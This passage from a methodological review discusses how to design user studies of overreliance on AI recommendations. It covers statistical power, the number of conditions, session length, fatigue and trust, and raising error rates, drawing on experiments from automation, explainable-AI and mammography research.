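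Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran into several of these problems in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, when they added to the vehicle task's low- and high-transparency conditions a third in which participants chose on each trial whether to see the fuller display. Each condition had 50 trials at 80% reliability, which meant ten errors. In the first experiment, with 73 people, the researchers mixed low- and high-transparency trials in one block and also divided the missions into high-risk and low-risk, leaving fewer errors in each combination. High transparency raised acceptance of correct recommendations from 88% to 92% but did not significantly change correct rejections or sensitivity. The researchers suspect that switching between displays kept people from settling on a way of reading them.

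The second experiment gave each of the three conditions its own block and used all six possible orders, so only about 15 of the 88 participants saw each order. In the first block, acceptance of correct recommendations and sensitivity did not differ between conditions. In the last block, people with high transparency did better on both measures than people with low transparency. Participants seem to have needed practice before the fuller display helped them, so a result averaged over blocks understates its benefit for experienced users. The researchers could not rule out that including the third condition had itself hidden the benefit they had found before.

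People also differ in how much an explanation helps them. If the effect has variance *v* across people, this adds *v*/*n* to the variance of the within-participant estimate, and extra error trials cannot reduce it. In the example with six errors, a standard deviation of 15 points in the effect raises the number of people needed from 47 to 55. This is still well below the 104 needed with separate groups, where the spread of scores already includes this variation.

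### Many conditions, few errors in each

When a study has *C* conditions instead of two, the 4 in both variance formulas becomes 2*C* for any comparison of two conditions. The next table shows the power to detect the fall from 50% to 35% with 100 people and six errors per person, without adjusting for multiple comparisons, carry-over or differences in how much people benefit.

| Conditions | Errors per person in each, within participants | Power | People in each, between participants | Power |
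|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 98% | 50 | 79% |
| 3 | 2 | 92% | about 33 | 62% |
| 6 | 1 | 66% | about 17 | 36% |

A researcher could avoid dividing the six errors by adding a 120-trial block for each condition, but that lengthens the session and tires people.

Groups of 15 to 20 people per condition are not unusual. *Engaging with AI* (2025) assigned 108 people to six kinds of decision support for planning diabetic meals, 18 to each, and asked each person 20 questions. If 95% of the recommendations were correct, a study of that size would collect about 18 responses to wrong recommendations per condition. An older study described in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* divided 116 people among eight versions of a recommender system.

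In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) divided 136 people among nine conditions. Participants read a short passage, a question about it and a language model's answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Some saw highlighted words, chosen by an algorithm or other people. Others saw a written explanation from a person or ChatGPT, and two control groups saw no explanation. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. The smallest groups had 15 people, so the overreliance rate for each of those groups was based on only 60 judgements of wrong answers.

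Overall, participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers. The share of answers they judged correctly ranged from 67.5% with ChatGPT's explanations to 80.8% with highlights from the integrated gradients algorithm. The control groups scored 79.2% and 72.5%. The researchers used different questions for the highlights and the written explanations, so they tested the two sets separately and found no significant difference within either set.

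If people differ as much as in the running example, two groups of 15 with four errors each give 80% power only for a difference in overreliance of about 31 points. Splitting the same 136 people between one explanation and one control would have lowered that to about 15 points. Pafla and colleagues call their study "too under-powered" to find or exclude the very small effects that an earlier meta-analysis had reported, but it would probably also have missed quite large ones.

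Dividing participants among nine conditions can leave far too few in each to detect differences in overreliance, but it was less of a problem for the study's other questions. Participants rated every explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong, and some of the differences were large. They rated highlights made by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, and the difference was significant even with groups of about 15.

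### Extra comparisons and interactions

More conditions also mean more ways to find a difference by chance. Three conditions allow three pairwise comparisons, and six allow 15. If none of the conditions differ and the researcher tests every pair at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 12% with three conditions and 37% with six.

A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For three comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.0167, and a difference must be 2.39 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The multiplier in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to about 10.5, so each group needs a third more people. In the between-participant example with six errors per participant, each group needs 69 people instead of 52. A study with three conditions then needs 207 people, twice as many as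 a study with two. A study with six conditions that makes all 15 comparisons needs 93 people per group, or 558 in all.

Researchers can also miss a difference between two conditions if they first test for any difference among all the conditions. In their second 2025 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity among the three transparency conditions (*p* = 0.07), so they did not compare low with high transparency. When they later pooled their two new experiments with four earlier ones, the 95% confidence interval for that comparison in the second experiment alone excluded zero. With only those two conditions, the same data would have given a significant result. Across all six experiments, high transparency improved sensitivity and acceptance of correct recommendations but not the rejection of wrong ones.

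Some researchers specify a few comparisons in advance and test them without correcting for multiple comparisons. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned 200 people to four levels of explanation correctness. Participants saw a wavy line with part of it highlighted and predicted whether a simulated classifier would label it A or B. The label depended on a peak or dip in one region, and the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that region. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants predicted 69.0% correctly when the highlighting covered the whole region, and 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% when it covered 85%, 70% and 55%.

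The researchers had planned five comparisons and did not correct for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each answered a separate question. Correcting would not have changed their conclusions. The falls from 100% to 70%, from 100% to 55% and from 85% to 70% would have remained significant at a threshold of 0.01. For the step from 70% to 55%, the data ruled out a reduction of ten points or more.

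The comparison of 100% with 85% was inconclusive. The estimated fall was 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Baer and colleagues had planned for 80% power to detect 8.6 points with 50 people per group, but scores varied more than they had assumed, so they would have needed a difference of about 10 points. The simulated classifier never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how well people could predict it, not whether they accepted wrong recommendations. Every test trial therefore counted towards the outcome, whereas a study of overreliance with 20 trials at 95% reliability would have had only one informative trial per person.

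Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes still more data. Suppose a researcher crosses explanation (present or absent) with reliability (high or low) and divides *n* people equally among the four combinations. Let σ² be the variance of one person's score. The overall effect of the explanation compares two halves of the sample, so its variance is 4σ²/*n*. The interaction is the effect at high reliability minus the effect at low reliability. It combines four averages, each from a quarter of the sample with variance 4σ²/*n*, so its variance is 16σ²/*n*. The standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people, or about 410 instead of 104 in the example.

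Plausible interactions are often smaller than the average effect. If an explanation lowers overreliance by 15 points at one level of reliability and 7.5 at the other, the average effect is 11.25 points and the interaction is 7.5. Detecting the interaction then takes nine times as many people as detecting the average effect.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested such an interaction in the vehicle task. They divided 193 people among four combinations of medium or high transparency and 65% or 90% reliability, and each person completed 120 trials. The program presented inaccurate information on 42 of those trials at 65% reliability and on 12 at 90%. It recommended the worse vehicle on at most that many trials, because it could get a detail wrong and still recommend the better one.

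Every participant saw at least 78 correct recommendations, and for these the interaction between transparency and reliability was clear. Gegoff and colleagues counted a response as a hit only if the person accepted the right plan and correctly judged whether the program's information was accurate. High transparency raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% overall. Lower reliability reduced hits when transparency was medium but not when it was high.

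The results for wrong recommendations were less certain. With high transparency, people rejected 76% of them at the lower reliability and 65% at the higher one, a significant difference. With medium transparency, reliability made no significant difference. The interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant (*p* = 0.12), so these results don't establish that the fuller display made people less careful with the more reliable program. At 90% reliability, where each person saw no more than 12 errors, people rejected 65% of wrong recommendations with high transparency and 67% with medium.

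### Choosing which conditions to drop

Each extra condition takes error trials away from the study's main comparison, so a researcher should include one only if the research question justifies it. To find out whether the accuracy of highlighting matters at all, a researcher could keep only the 100% and 55% levels from the experiment by Baer and colleagues, where scores differed by 16.5 points. To find out whether a small improvement matters, they would need the 100% and 85% levels. With 100 people at each of those two levels instead of about 50, and the same spread of scores, power to detect a true fall of 6.6 points would have been about 72% instead of 48%.

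Dropping an extreme condition can make a difference harder to detect because it narrows the contrast. Gegoff and colleagues left out the lowest level of transparency, which had consistently done badly in earlier studies. That avoided another group, but it left them comparing a fairly informative display with a more informative one. Halving a difference quadruples the sample needed to detect it. When the question is whether explanations help at all, it is usually better to drop a middle level.

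A condition without recommendations has no overreliance rate, because participants have no recommendations to accept. Such a condition can still be essential, as in Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, which aimed to separate the effect of extra information from the effect of the recommendation itself. If researchers only need to know how well people perform alone, they can measure that in a pilot, as was done for the maze study.

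Researchers can often give up a second factor, such as reliability or risk, more easily than they can give up explanations. If they hold that factor constant, they learn about only one setting, but they can put every error trial in that setting. Tatasciore and colleagues dropped the division into high-risk and low-risk missions after the first of their 2025 experiments, where it had made no difference to accuracy.

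Researchers with several versions of an explanation can run a pilot to eliminate those that people misread or ignore, using ratings and comprehension questions that don't depend on automation errors. If the remaining versions are based on the same idea, the researchers can decide in advance to pool them and compare them with the control. The result is then an average effect across those versions.

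If each explanation is compared separately with a shared control, the control group should be larger than the others, because every comparison uses it. With *m* explanations and equally variable scores, the best size for the control group is √*m* times that of each explanation group. With five explanations and 100 people, the control group would have about 31 people and each explanation group about 14, which reduces the variance of each comparison by 13% compared with six equal groups. Dropping one explanation and keeping the groups equal reduces it by 17%.

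## Why longer sessions do not solve the problem

A researcher who has cut a study down to the conditions that matter can still try to collect more errors by giving each participant more trials. With a system of reliability *r*, the number of trials needed for *k* errors is

*N* = *k* / (1 − *r*).

The table shows how long it takes to collect ten errors if each trial lasts 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is reasonable for a task like vehicle selection, where people had up to 25 seconds to decide and then saw feedback.

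| Reliability | Trials for ten errors | Time for one condition | Time for two conditions, within participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 25 min | 50 min |
| 90% | 100 | 50 min | 1 h 40 min |
| 95% | 200 | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 20 min |
| 99% | 1,000 | 8 h 20 min | 16 h 40 min |

Even at ten seconds a trial, ten errors at 99% reliability would take nearly three hours per condition.

Even in a session that people could sit through, participants may change between their first error trial and their tenth, which the sample-size formulas treat as a repeat of the first. They may be tired and paying less attention. They may trust the system more after a run of correct recommendations. They may also have learned how to do the task, how the system behaves and how to read the explanation. A break should reduce tiredness but not trust, and an error that the participant notices should reduce trust but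 not tiredness. Neither should undo much of the learning. All three changes can make people faster, so falling response times don't show which one is responsible.

### Falling attention and growing trust

People who watch for a rare, unpredictable event tend to miss it more often as time passes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes this loss of vigilance from complacency, which is uncritical reliance on a system whose competence people overestimate.

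*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested how well people caught a single failure at different points in a 30-minute session. One group did three flight-simulation tasks at once, including monitoring an automated engine display. A second group only monitored the engine display, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. In the three-task and vigilance groups, more people caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine did equally well at both times. Each participant met only one failure, so earlier failures could not have affected their responses. Falling attention is enough to explain the decline in the vigilance task, while the people doing three tasks may also have come to trust the automation.

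Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied complacency in an earlier experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. An automated routine detected malfunctions, and participants had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at a high or low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer failures than people with alternating reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well under either pattern. In a user study with 30-second trials, 20 minutes is 40 trials, which would include only two errors at 95% reliability.

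In a similar experiment with 24 people, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reported detection rates for twelve ten-minute blocks in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block. The gap then widened because the variable-reliability group improved, catching more than 80% of failures after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group stayed at a low level. Constant reliability may have prevented improvement more than it caused people to let their guard down over time.

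These operators had to notice failures while busy with other work. Participants in most studies of explanations do one task and make a decision on every trial, so they may be less prone to this kind of complacency.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a task closer to accepting or rejecting a recommendation. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis against the system's readings before confirming it. The session ended with a wrong diagnosis, which came after either five or 20 correct ones. Half the participants had also seen the aid fail at the start.

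Trust ratings rose as the aid gave more correct diagnoses, but participants were no more likely to accept its wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among participants who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after 20. With only one response from each person, the comparison would probably have missed any difference smaller than 30 percentage points, so a long run of correct advice could still make people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

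Seeing an earlier failure made a larger difference. Only 4.5% of people who had seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. In the longer sessions, people who had seen a failure slowly regained trust over the next 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking more thoroughly than people who had not seen one, looking at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis rather than 92%.

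If every error makes people more careful about the next, adding errors changes what the study measures. Suppose people accept 20.4% of first errors and 4.5% of all later ones. A study with ten errors per person would find an average overreliance rate of about 6%. That average mostly describes people who already know the system can fail. Users of a highly reliable system may go a long time without seeing it fail, and the researcher may care most about how they respond to the first error.

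### Learning how reliable the system is

People can learn from an error only if they find out about it. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted how much they relied on an AI adviser to match its quality only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had misled them every time convinced them just as easily as one that had never made a mistake.

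Even with feedback, people learn slowly. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each of their 120 or 160 decisions, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent outcome had a large effect on their estimates.

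Strickland and colleagues compared several models of this learning. One of the simplest is

new estimate = old estimate + *α*(outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. The model that fitted best overall keeps two such estimates, one slow and one fast, and switches to the fast one when they differ by enough. The slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 in the various conditions.

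Suppose a participant starts out believing that a 95% reliable system is right 70% of the time. With the simple rule and a learning rate of 0.03, their estimate would reach 81% on average after 20 trials and 90% after about 53. At a rate of 0.01, it would still be below 88% after 120 trials. Participants' beliefs could therefore keep changing for much or all of a 120-trial session.

People also differ in how they learn. For 83% of the students, one model fitted clearly better than the rest. Among these students, the best model included no learning for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition. Trust also does not always grow with experience. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants received feedback on their performance, and trust fell across the blocks in both groups and did not follow the changes in the automation's reliability.

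### Fifty biographies in one session or ten

Zhang and colleagues suspected that long series of trials were causing the overreliance that many studies report. They had 47 people do the biography task. Some judged all 50 biographies in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, some people saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the prediction in colour, and others did not. One prediction in every five was wrong, so they could calculate an overreliance rate for each block of five.

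In the single session, the fitted overreliance rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

Splitting the series did not clearly help. Among people who saw explanations, overreliance rose just as fast over ten short sessions as over one long one, and the fitted rate was about 11 percentage points higher throughout. Among people without explanations, overreliance fell from about 56% to 51% over the short sessions. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but the researchers advise caution because the groups were small and the data noisy.

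Another reason for caution is that the analysis treated the blocks as independent, although the same people contributed to all of them. When Zhang and colleagues compared participants' individual overreliance rates, they found no significant effect of splitting the sessions (*p* = 0.21) or of explanations (*p* = 0.48).

With about 12 people in each of the four groups, a group's rate for one block had a standard error of about 14 points. If people differed as much as in the running example, the comparison between one session and ten had 80% power only for a difference of about 20 points or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit from shorter sessions.

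Tiredness, growing trust and learning to skim could each explain the rise in overreliance equally well. The ten short sessions were meant to reduce tiredness, but participants complained about how many there were, and the researchers doubt that the sessions had the intended effect.

Participants can also neglect explanations in a short study. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, gave 283 people only 15 tasks each. Participants predicted whether a university student would graduate or drop out, saw a system's recommendation, and then made a final choice. To test attention in the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the system's advice.

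Quick final decisions were about as accurate as slow ones, so participants had not simply stopped trying. They took about half as long over their final choice when the system's answer matched their first one, as it always did on the task with the hidden instruction. Spillner and colleagues concluded that people seldom read an explanation closely when it supports what they already think. If participants are fairly good at the task themselves, a highly reliable system's answers will match theirs on most trials, and a longer session will give them more practice at skipping the explanation.

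In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), participants who overrelied on the AI early in the study tended to do so later. This supports the variance formulas' assumption that differences between people persist during a session, although the group average can still drift.

### When the effect of an explanation changes

If overreliance rises by the same amount in every condition during the session, the difference between conditions stays the same. The problem is more serious if the explanation's effect changes during the session, because the study then estimates the average effect at the points where errors happened to occur.

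Effects can shrink with repetition. In *When less is (sometimes) more*, Gambarota, Bruno and colleagues (2025) tested 214 students on three classic reaction-time tasks, with about 330 trials in each. They repeated the analysis, including more trials each time. One effect stayed stable and the other two shrank. For those two, statistical significance, which depends on the ratio of the effect to its standard error, stopped improving around the middle of the experiment.

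In the running example, an explanation lowers overreliance from 50% to 35%. Suppose this 15-point benefit fades steadily to nothing over a 400-trial session with a 95% reliable system. The benefit then averages 7.5 points over the 20 errors, and the study needs about 141 people per group for 80% power. If the researcher stopped after 120 trials and six errors, the benefit would average 12.75 points and the study would need about 72 people per group. The longer session would take more than three times as long and need about twice as many people.

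Learning can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the explanation has no effect for the first 120 trials, while people learn to use it, and then lowers overreliance by 15 points. A study that ended at trial 120 would show no benefit, however many people took part. A 400-trial study would show an average benefit of 10.5 points, or the full 15 if the researcher analysed only the last 14 errors.

Some evidence supports this kind of delay. In the vehicle task, the fuller display improved performance in the last block of the session but not in the first. Eight people took part in repeated sessions for *X-ToM* (2019), and their reliance on the system improved significantly only after 2.5 sessions for one of its reasoning processes and 4.5 sessions for two others. The sample was very small, but a single session would have missed the change.

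More exposure to an explanation doesn't guarantee that people learn to use it. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people who spent more time alone with static explanations came to rate them harder to use, while people who could discuss them with a conversational system rated them easier. These ratings are opinions, though, and people's decisions might have changed differently.

An explanation might also help mainly by preventing complacency, in which case its benefit would appear only after people without explanations had started to become complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nothing explains the system's behaviour. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) suggests that extensive experience with a highly reliable system may severely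 impair people's ability to notice unexpected states. Researchers interested in experienced users may therefore need long sessions, regardless of their effect on statistical power.

### Practice blocks, breaks and error positions

One remedy is to let people learn first and measure them afterwards. Douer and Meyer (2021), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green signal showed an automated system's classification. Each student did two blocks of 50 trials with each of two systems. The researchers told them that the first block was mainly for learning and that their score in the second would count.

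Douer and Meyer chose this length as a compromise. The theory they were testing assumes that a person's ability to tell good items from bad ones stays constant, so both learning and fatigue could have distorted the results. They reasoned that, for such a simple task, 50 trials would be enough to complete the learning and another 50 would be too few to tire anyone. The order in which participants used the systems had no significant effect on the main behavioural measure.

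The compromise used half the trials for practice. The better of the two systems was wrong about 13% of the time, so it made six or seven errors in the scored block. A 95% reliable system would have made two or three. A complicated explanation would probably take longer to learn than a coloured signal, so a session of the same length would include even fewer scored errors.

The researcher also has to decide whether the practice block should contain errors. Participants who see no errors in practice may conclude that the system never fails, but seeing errors may make them more careful before the scored trials begin, as people in the life-support experiment became after an early failure. The better choice depends on whether the intended users will already have seen the system make mistakes.

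Breaks mainly help with tiredness. If a researcher limits each sitting to 50 trials (25 minutes), collecting ten automation errors takes four sittings at 95% reliability and 20 at 99%. Between sittings, people may forget how to read the explanation or drop out of the study. If more people drop out of one condition than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable.

Researchers can also control when the errors appear. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues had found that people overrelied on a system if they saw its correct answers first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this order matters. In its experiment, 359 people looked at 40 blurred images on which a fictitious system had drawn a box to show where it had found a face, and they either confirmed the box or moved it. Everyone saw 16 wrong boxes.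 One group saw 12 of them in the first half, another saw 12 in the second half, and a third saw eight in each half.

The order made little difference. When the system had misplaced the box on a difficult image, people's final box overlapped with that box by 19% on average if most errors had come early, and by 24% in the other two groups. In a second experiment, 354 people saw a system that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session. The researchers then said they had updated the system, and the groups agreed with it about equally often in the second session. But with so many errors, everyone had many chances to learn that the system was fallible. When errors are rare, the position of the first one may matter more.

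Placing one error in each block, as in the biography experiment, prevents errors from bunching together and lets the researcher track overreliance through the session. But participants may notice the pattern. With one error in every block of 20 trials, someone who caught an error on the third trial of a block could safely accept the next 17 recommendations. Varying the distance between errors makes them harder to predict. If errors occur at the same positions in every condition, drift that affects all participants equally does not bias the comparison.

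Finally, researchers can test whether the explanation's effect changes over the session by including trial position in the statistical analysis. This test has little power when errors are few. In the running example, with 50 people per group and six errors per person, comparing the first three errors with the last three gives 80% power only if the explanation's effect changes by about 20 points, which is more than the entire 15-point effect.

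Researchers also cannot use trial position to separate tiredness from trust if both grow during the session. The life-support experiment had this problem, because people who saw 20 correct diagnoses before the final error had also worked for two hours instead of 30 minutes. A researcher could separate the two by placing an error at the same time for everyone but varying the number of correct recommendations since the previous error.

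## How raising the error rate changes behaviour

Researchers who need more error trials usually keep the session the same length and show participants a larger share of wrong recommendations than the real system makes, which is called error enrichment. In a 40-trial session, a 95% reliable system makes two errors. Raising the error rate to 25% gives each participant ten, and reduces the sample needed to detect a fall in overreliance from 50% to 35% from 98 people per group to 42.

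Researchers can raise the error rate by using a system's real mistakes. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) used a neural network that classifies handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy. They collected mistakes from several runs of the network and assembled sets in which between 3% and 60% of the classifications were wrong. A simulated system, like the one in the vehicle task, has no real error rate, so the relevant comparison is between its simulated rate and the rate of the systems the researchers want to draw conclusions about.

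The reduction in participants assumes that people treat each of the ten errors as they would have treated one of the two. But people who often see the system fail may check more of its recommendations, as participants in the life-support experiment did after an early failure. They may also come to expect errors, so that when they check, they read an odd detail as a mistake instead of letting it pass. Either change would make overreliance lower in the experiment than in ordinary use.

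### When a system almost never fails

In Foroughi and colleagues' study of near-perfect automation, 73 people monitored search feeds that failed only twice in 40 minutes. Of these participants, 34% correctly identified the missed target and 67% the false alarm. Trust in the system rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. Eye tracking showed that those who detected the failures had looked at the central sensor feed for longer and switched to it more often.

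Everyone in that study saw the same two failures, so the results can't show how many people would have caught them if failures had been common, or whether false alarms are generally easier to notice than misses. Such a realistic design also makes the effect of an explanation hard to test. With half the participants in each condition and one miss per person, the study would have had 80% power only for a difference in detection of at least about 31 percentage points.

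*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates how much people adjust after seeing more errors. In this preregistered experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

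The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the success rate they had just seen to continue, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively. Participants bid less after seeing more errors, as expected, but their bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20. They had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool.

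A researcher who raises the error rate also chooses which errors to add. Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones, but the difference in bids was about one cent and not significant. The exception was people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, who bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. However, all these bids measure willingness to use a tool, not whether a participant would have accepted a particular wrong diagram.

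More errors can make people more lenient towards each one. Ford and colleagues asked participants to rate how correct each classification was on a five-point scale. Wrong classifications averaged 1.23 when 3% were wrong, 1.93 when 30% were and 1.99 when 60% were, even though people trusted the system less at the higher error rates. Perhaps an error looks worse among 29 correct answers than among 12. But 3% of 30 items is only one item, so the rating at the lowest error rate may depend a lot on the particular digit people saw.

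### Rare targets

Most of the evidence on how people treat rare events comes from studies of visual search, where people look for targets such as a tumour on a scan or a weapon in a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared on half the trials, 16% when they appeared on a tenth, and 30% when they appeared on one in a hundred.

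Wolfe and Van Wert later attributed the effect to two changes. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Enrichment could distort a study of overreliance in two very similar ways, by changing how much people check and how readily they conclude that something is wrong.

The effect seems to extend to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, too small a change for the 14 radiologists to notice. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases, half with cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

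The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false positive rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), but the difference was not significant.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because people should if anything try harder when they believe the patient is real. They also explain why nobody can run the ideal comparison. Radiologists would immediately notice if even 10% of their screening cases had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms. At the pace of the laboratory session, reading 5,000 cases, 50 of them with cancer,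 would take each radiologist about 150 hours.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that changed people's expectations without changing the prevalence in the test images. In the experiment, 290 users of a crowdsourcing platform looked for blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. The platform told users the right answer after a third of the trials, and either 20% or 50% of the images in those trials showed blasts, depending on the condition. The remaining trials gave no feedback, and 20% of their images showed blasts in both conditions.

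When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When blasts made up 50%, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer together. The feedback images evidently affected how people judged the others. Users also had a reason to adapt to the feedback images, because only those counted towards the prizes. Balanced feedback also raised the overall share of blasts that users saw from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may not explain the whole change. Seeing errors in a practice block with feedback could affect judgements in the scored trials in the same way.

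A larger sample does not remove this kind of bias. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of the images showed them. Taking the majority verdict of several students raised the miss rate, because most of them were wrong in the same direction. Enrichment reduces chance variation, but so could adding participants. If enrichment introduces a bias, adding participants only makes the biased estimate more precise.

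### Why rare targets differ from rare system errors

These studies varied how often a target appeared, which is not the same as varying how often a system is wrong, and the two rates can be far apart. The next table shows what users of a cancer detection program would see at two levels of prevalence if the program flagged 90% of cancers and correctly cleared 95% of healthy cases.

| | 1% of cases have cancer | 50% of cases have cancer |
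|---|---|---|
| All recommendations that are wrong | 5% | 7.5% |
| "Cancer" recommendations that are wrong | 85% | 5% |
| "No cancer" recommendations that are wrong | 0.1% | 9.5% |

In ordinary screening, readers learn that most of the program's flags are false and that its clear results are almost always right. Enriching the set with cancers barely changes the overall error rate, but it makes flags more reliable than clear results. It also makes the program's missed cancers, the event the researcher wants to study, about 50 times as common, from one case in 1,000 to one in 20.

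Studies of computer-aided detection often combine rare targets with frequent system errors. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed students 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer, alongside a message from a simulated aid. The aid was right 67% of the time. Its 100 errors were 90 false alarms and ten missed cancers, so the most dangerous kind of error was rare even though errors in general were common.

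Participants still relied on the aid too much when it failed. They missed fewer cancers when the aid gave only alerts, with a definite message ("Cancer Present"), than when it gave a verdict on every image. In Kunar's 2022 experiments, the aid marked an area of the image instead. Showing the mark only after people had searched for themselves reduced misses without increasing false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the mark, they chose to see it on only 34% of trials.

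Professional mammogram readers can repeat an aid's mistakes even when it is wrong very often. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, missing 14 cancers and raising 14 false alarms. Readers without the AI found 71% of the cancers it missed, while readers using it found 39% and searched those images slightly less actively.

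An error rate of 47% therefore did not make these readers suspicious enough to disregard the AI when it flagged nothing. They had little experience of working with AI, and 60 cases may be too few to learn how often it fails, especially for readers who aren't told the right answers. In cases where the AI gave a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Enrichment can thus leave plenty of overreliance to study, but the amount may differ at a realistic error rate.

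Someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation is in a sense searching for mistakes, so findings about rare targets in visual search may also apply to rare system errors. If they do, then as errors become rarer, people should accept a larger share of wrong recommendations and reject a smaller share of correct ones. The comparison is closest when checking means a long search that people can cut short, as with a mammogram or a page of source documents. It is weaker when one glance at an explanation exposes the mistake. People searching for a tumour also don't usually start with a proposed answer. The direction of the effect probably carries over to many tasks, but the size does not, so the rise from 12% to 30% in missed cancers can't be used to predict an overreliance rate.

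### Whether the benefit of an explanation changes too

Raising the error rate might change how much people over-rely on the automation without changing how much an explanation helps them, or it might change both. If only overreliance changes, a study with a raised error rate still correctly measures whether the explanation helps and by how much, which is what most researchers ask.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) argues that the differences between its study arms remain valid despite the added cancers, because every arm was enriched equally and the study compared each reader's performance across randomly assigned conditions. The paper accepts that these cancers may have made readers more vigilant, and it warns against treating its rates of error correction as estimates for real screening.

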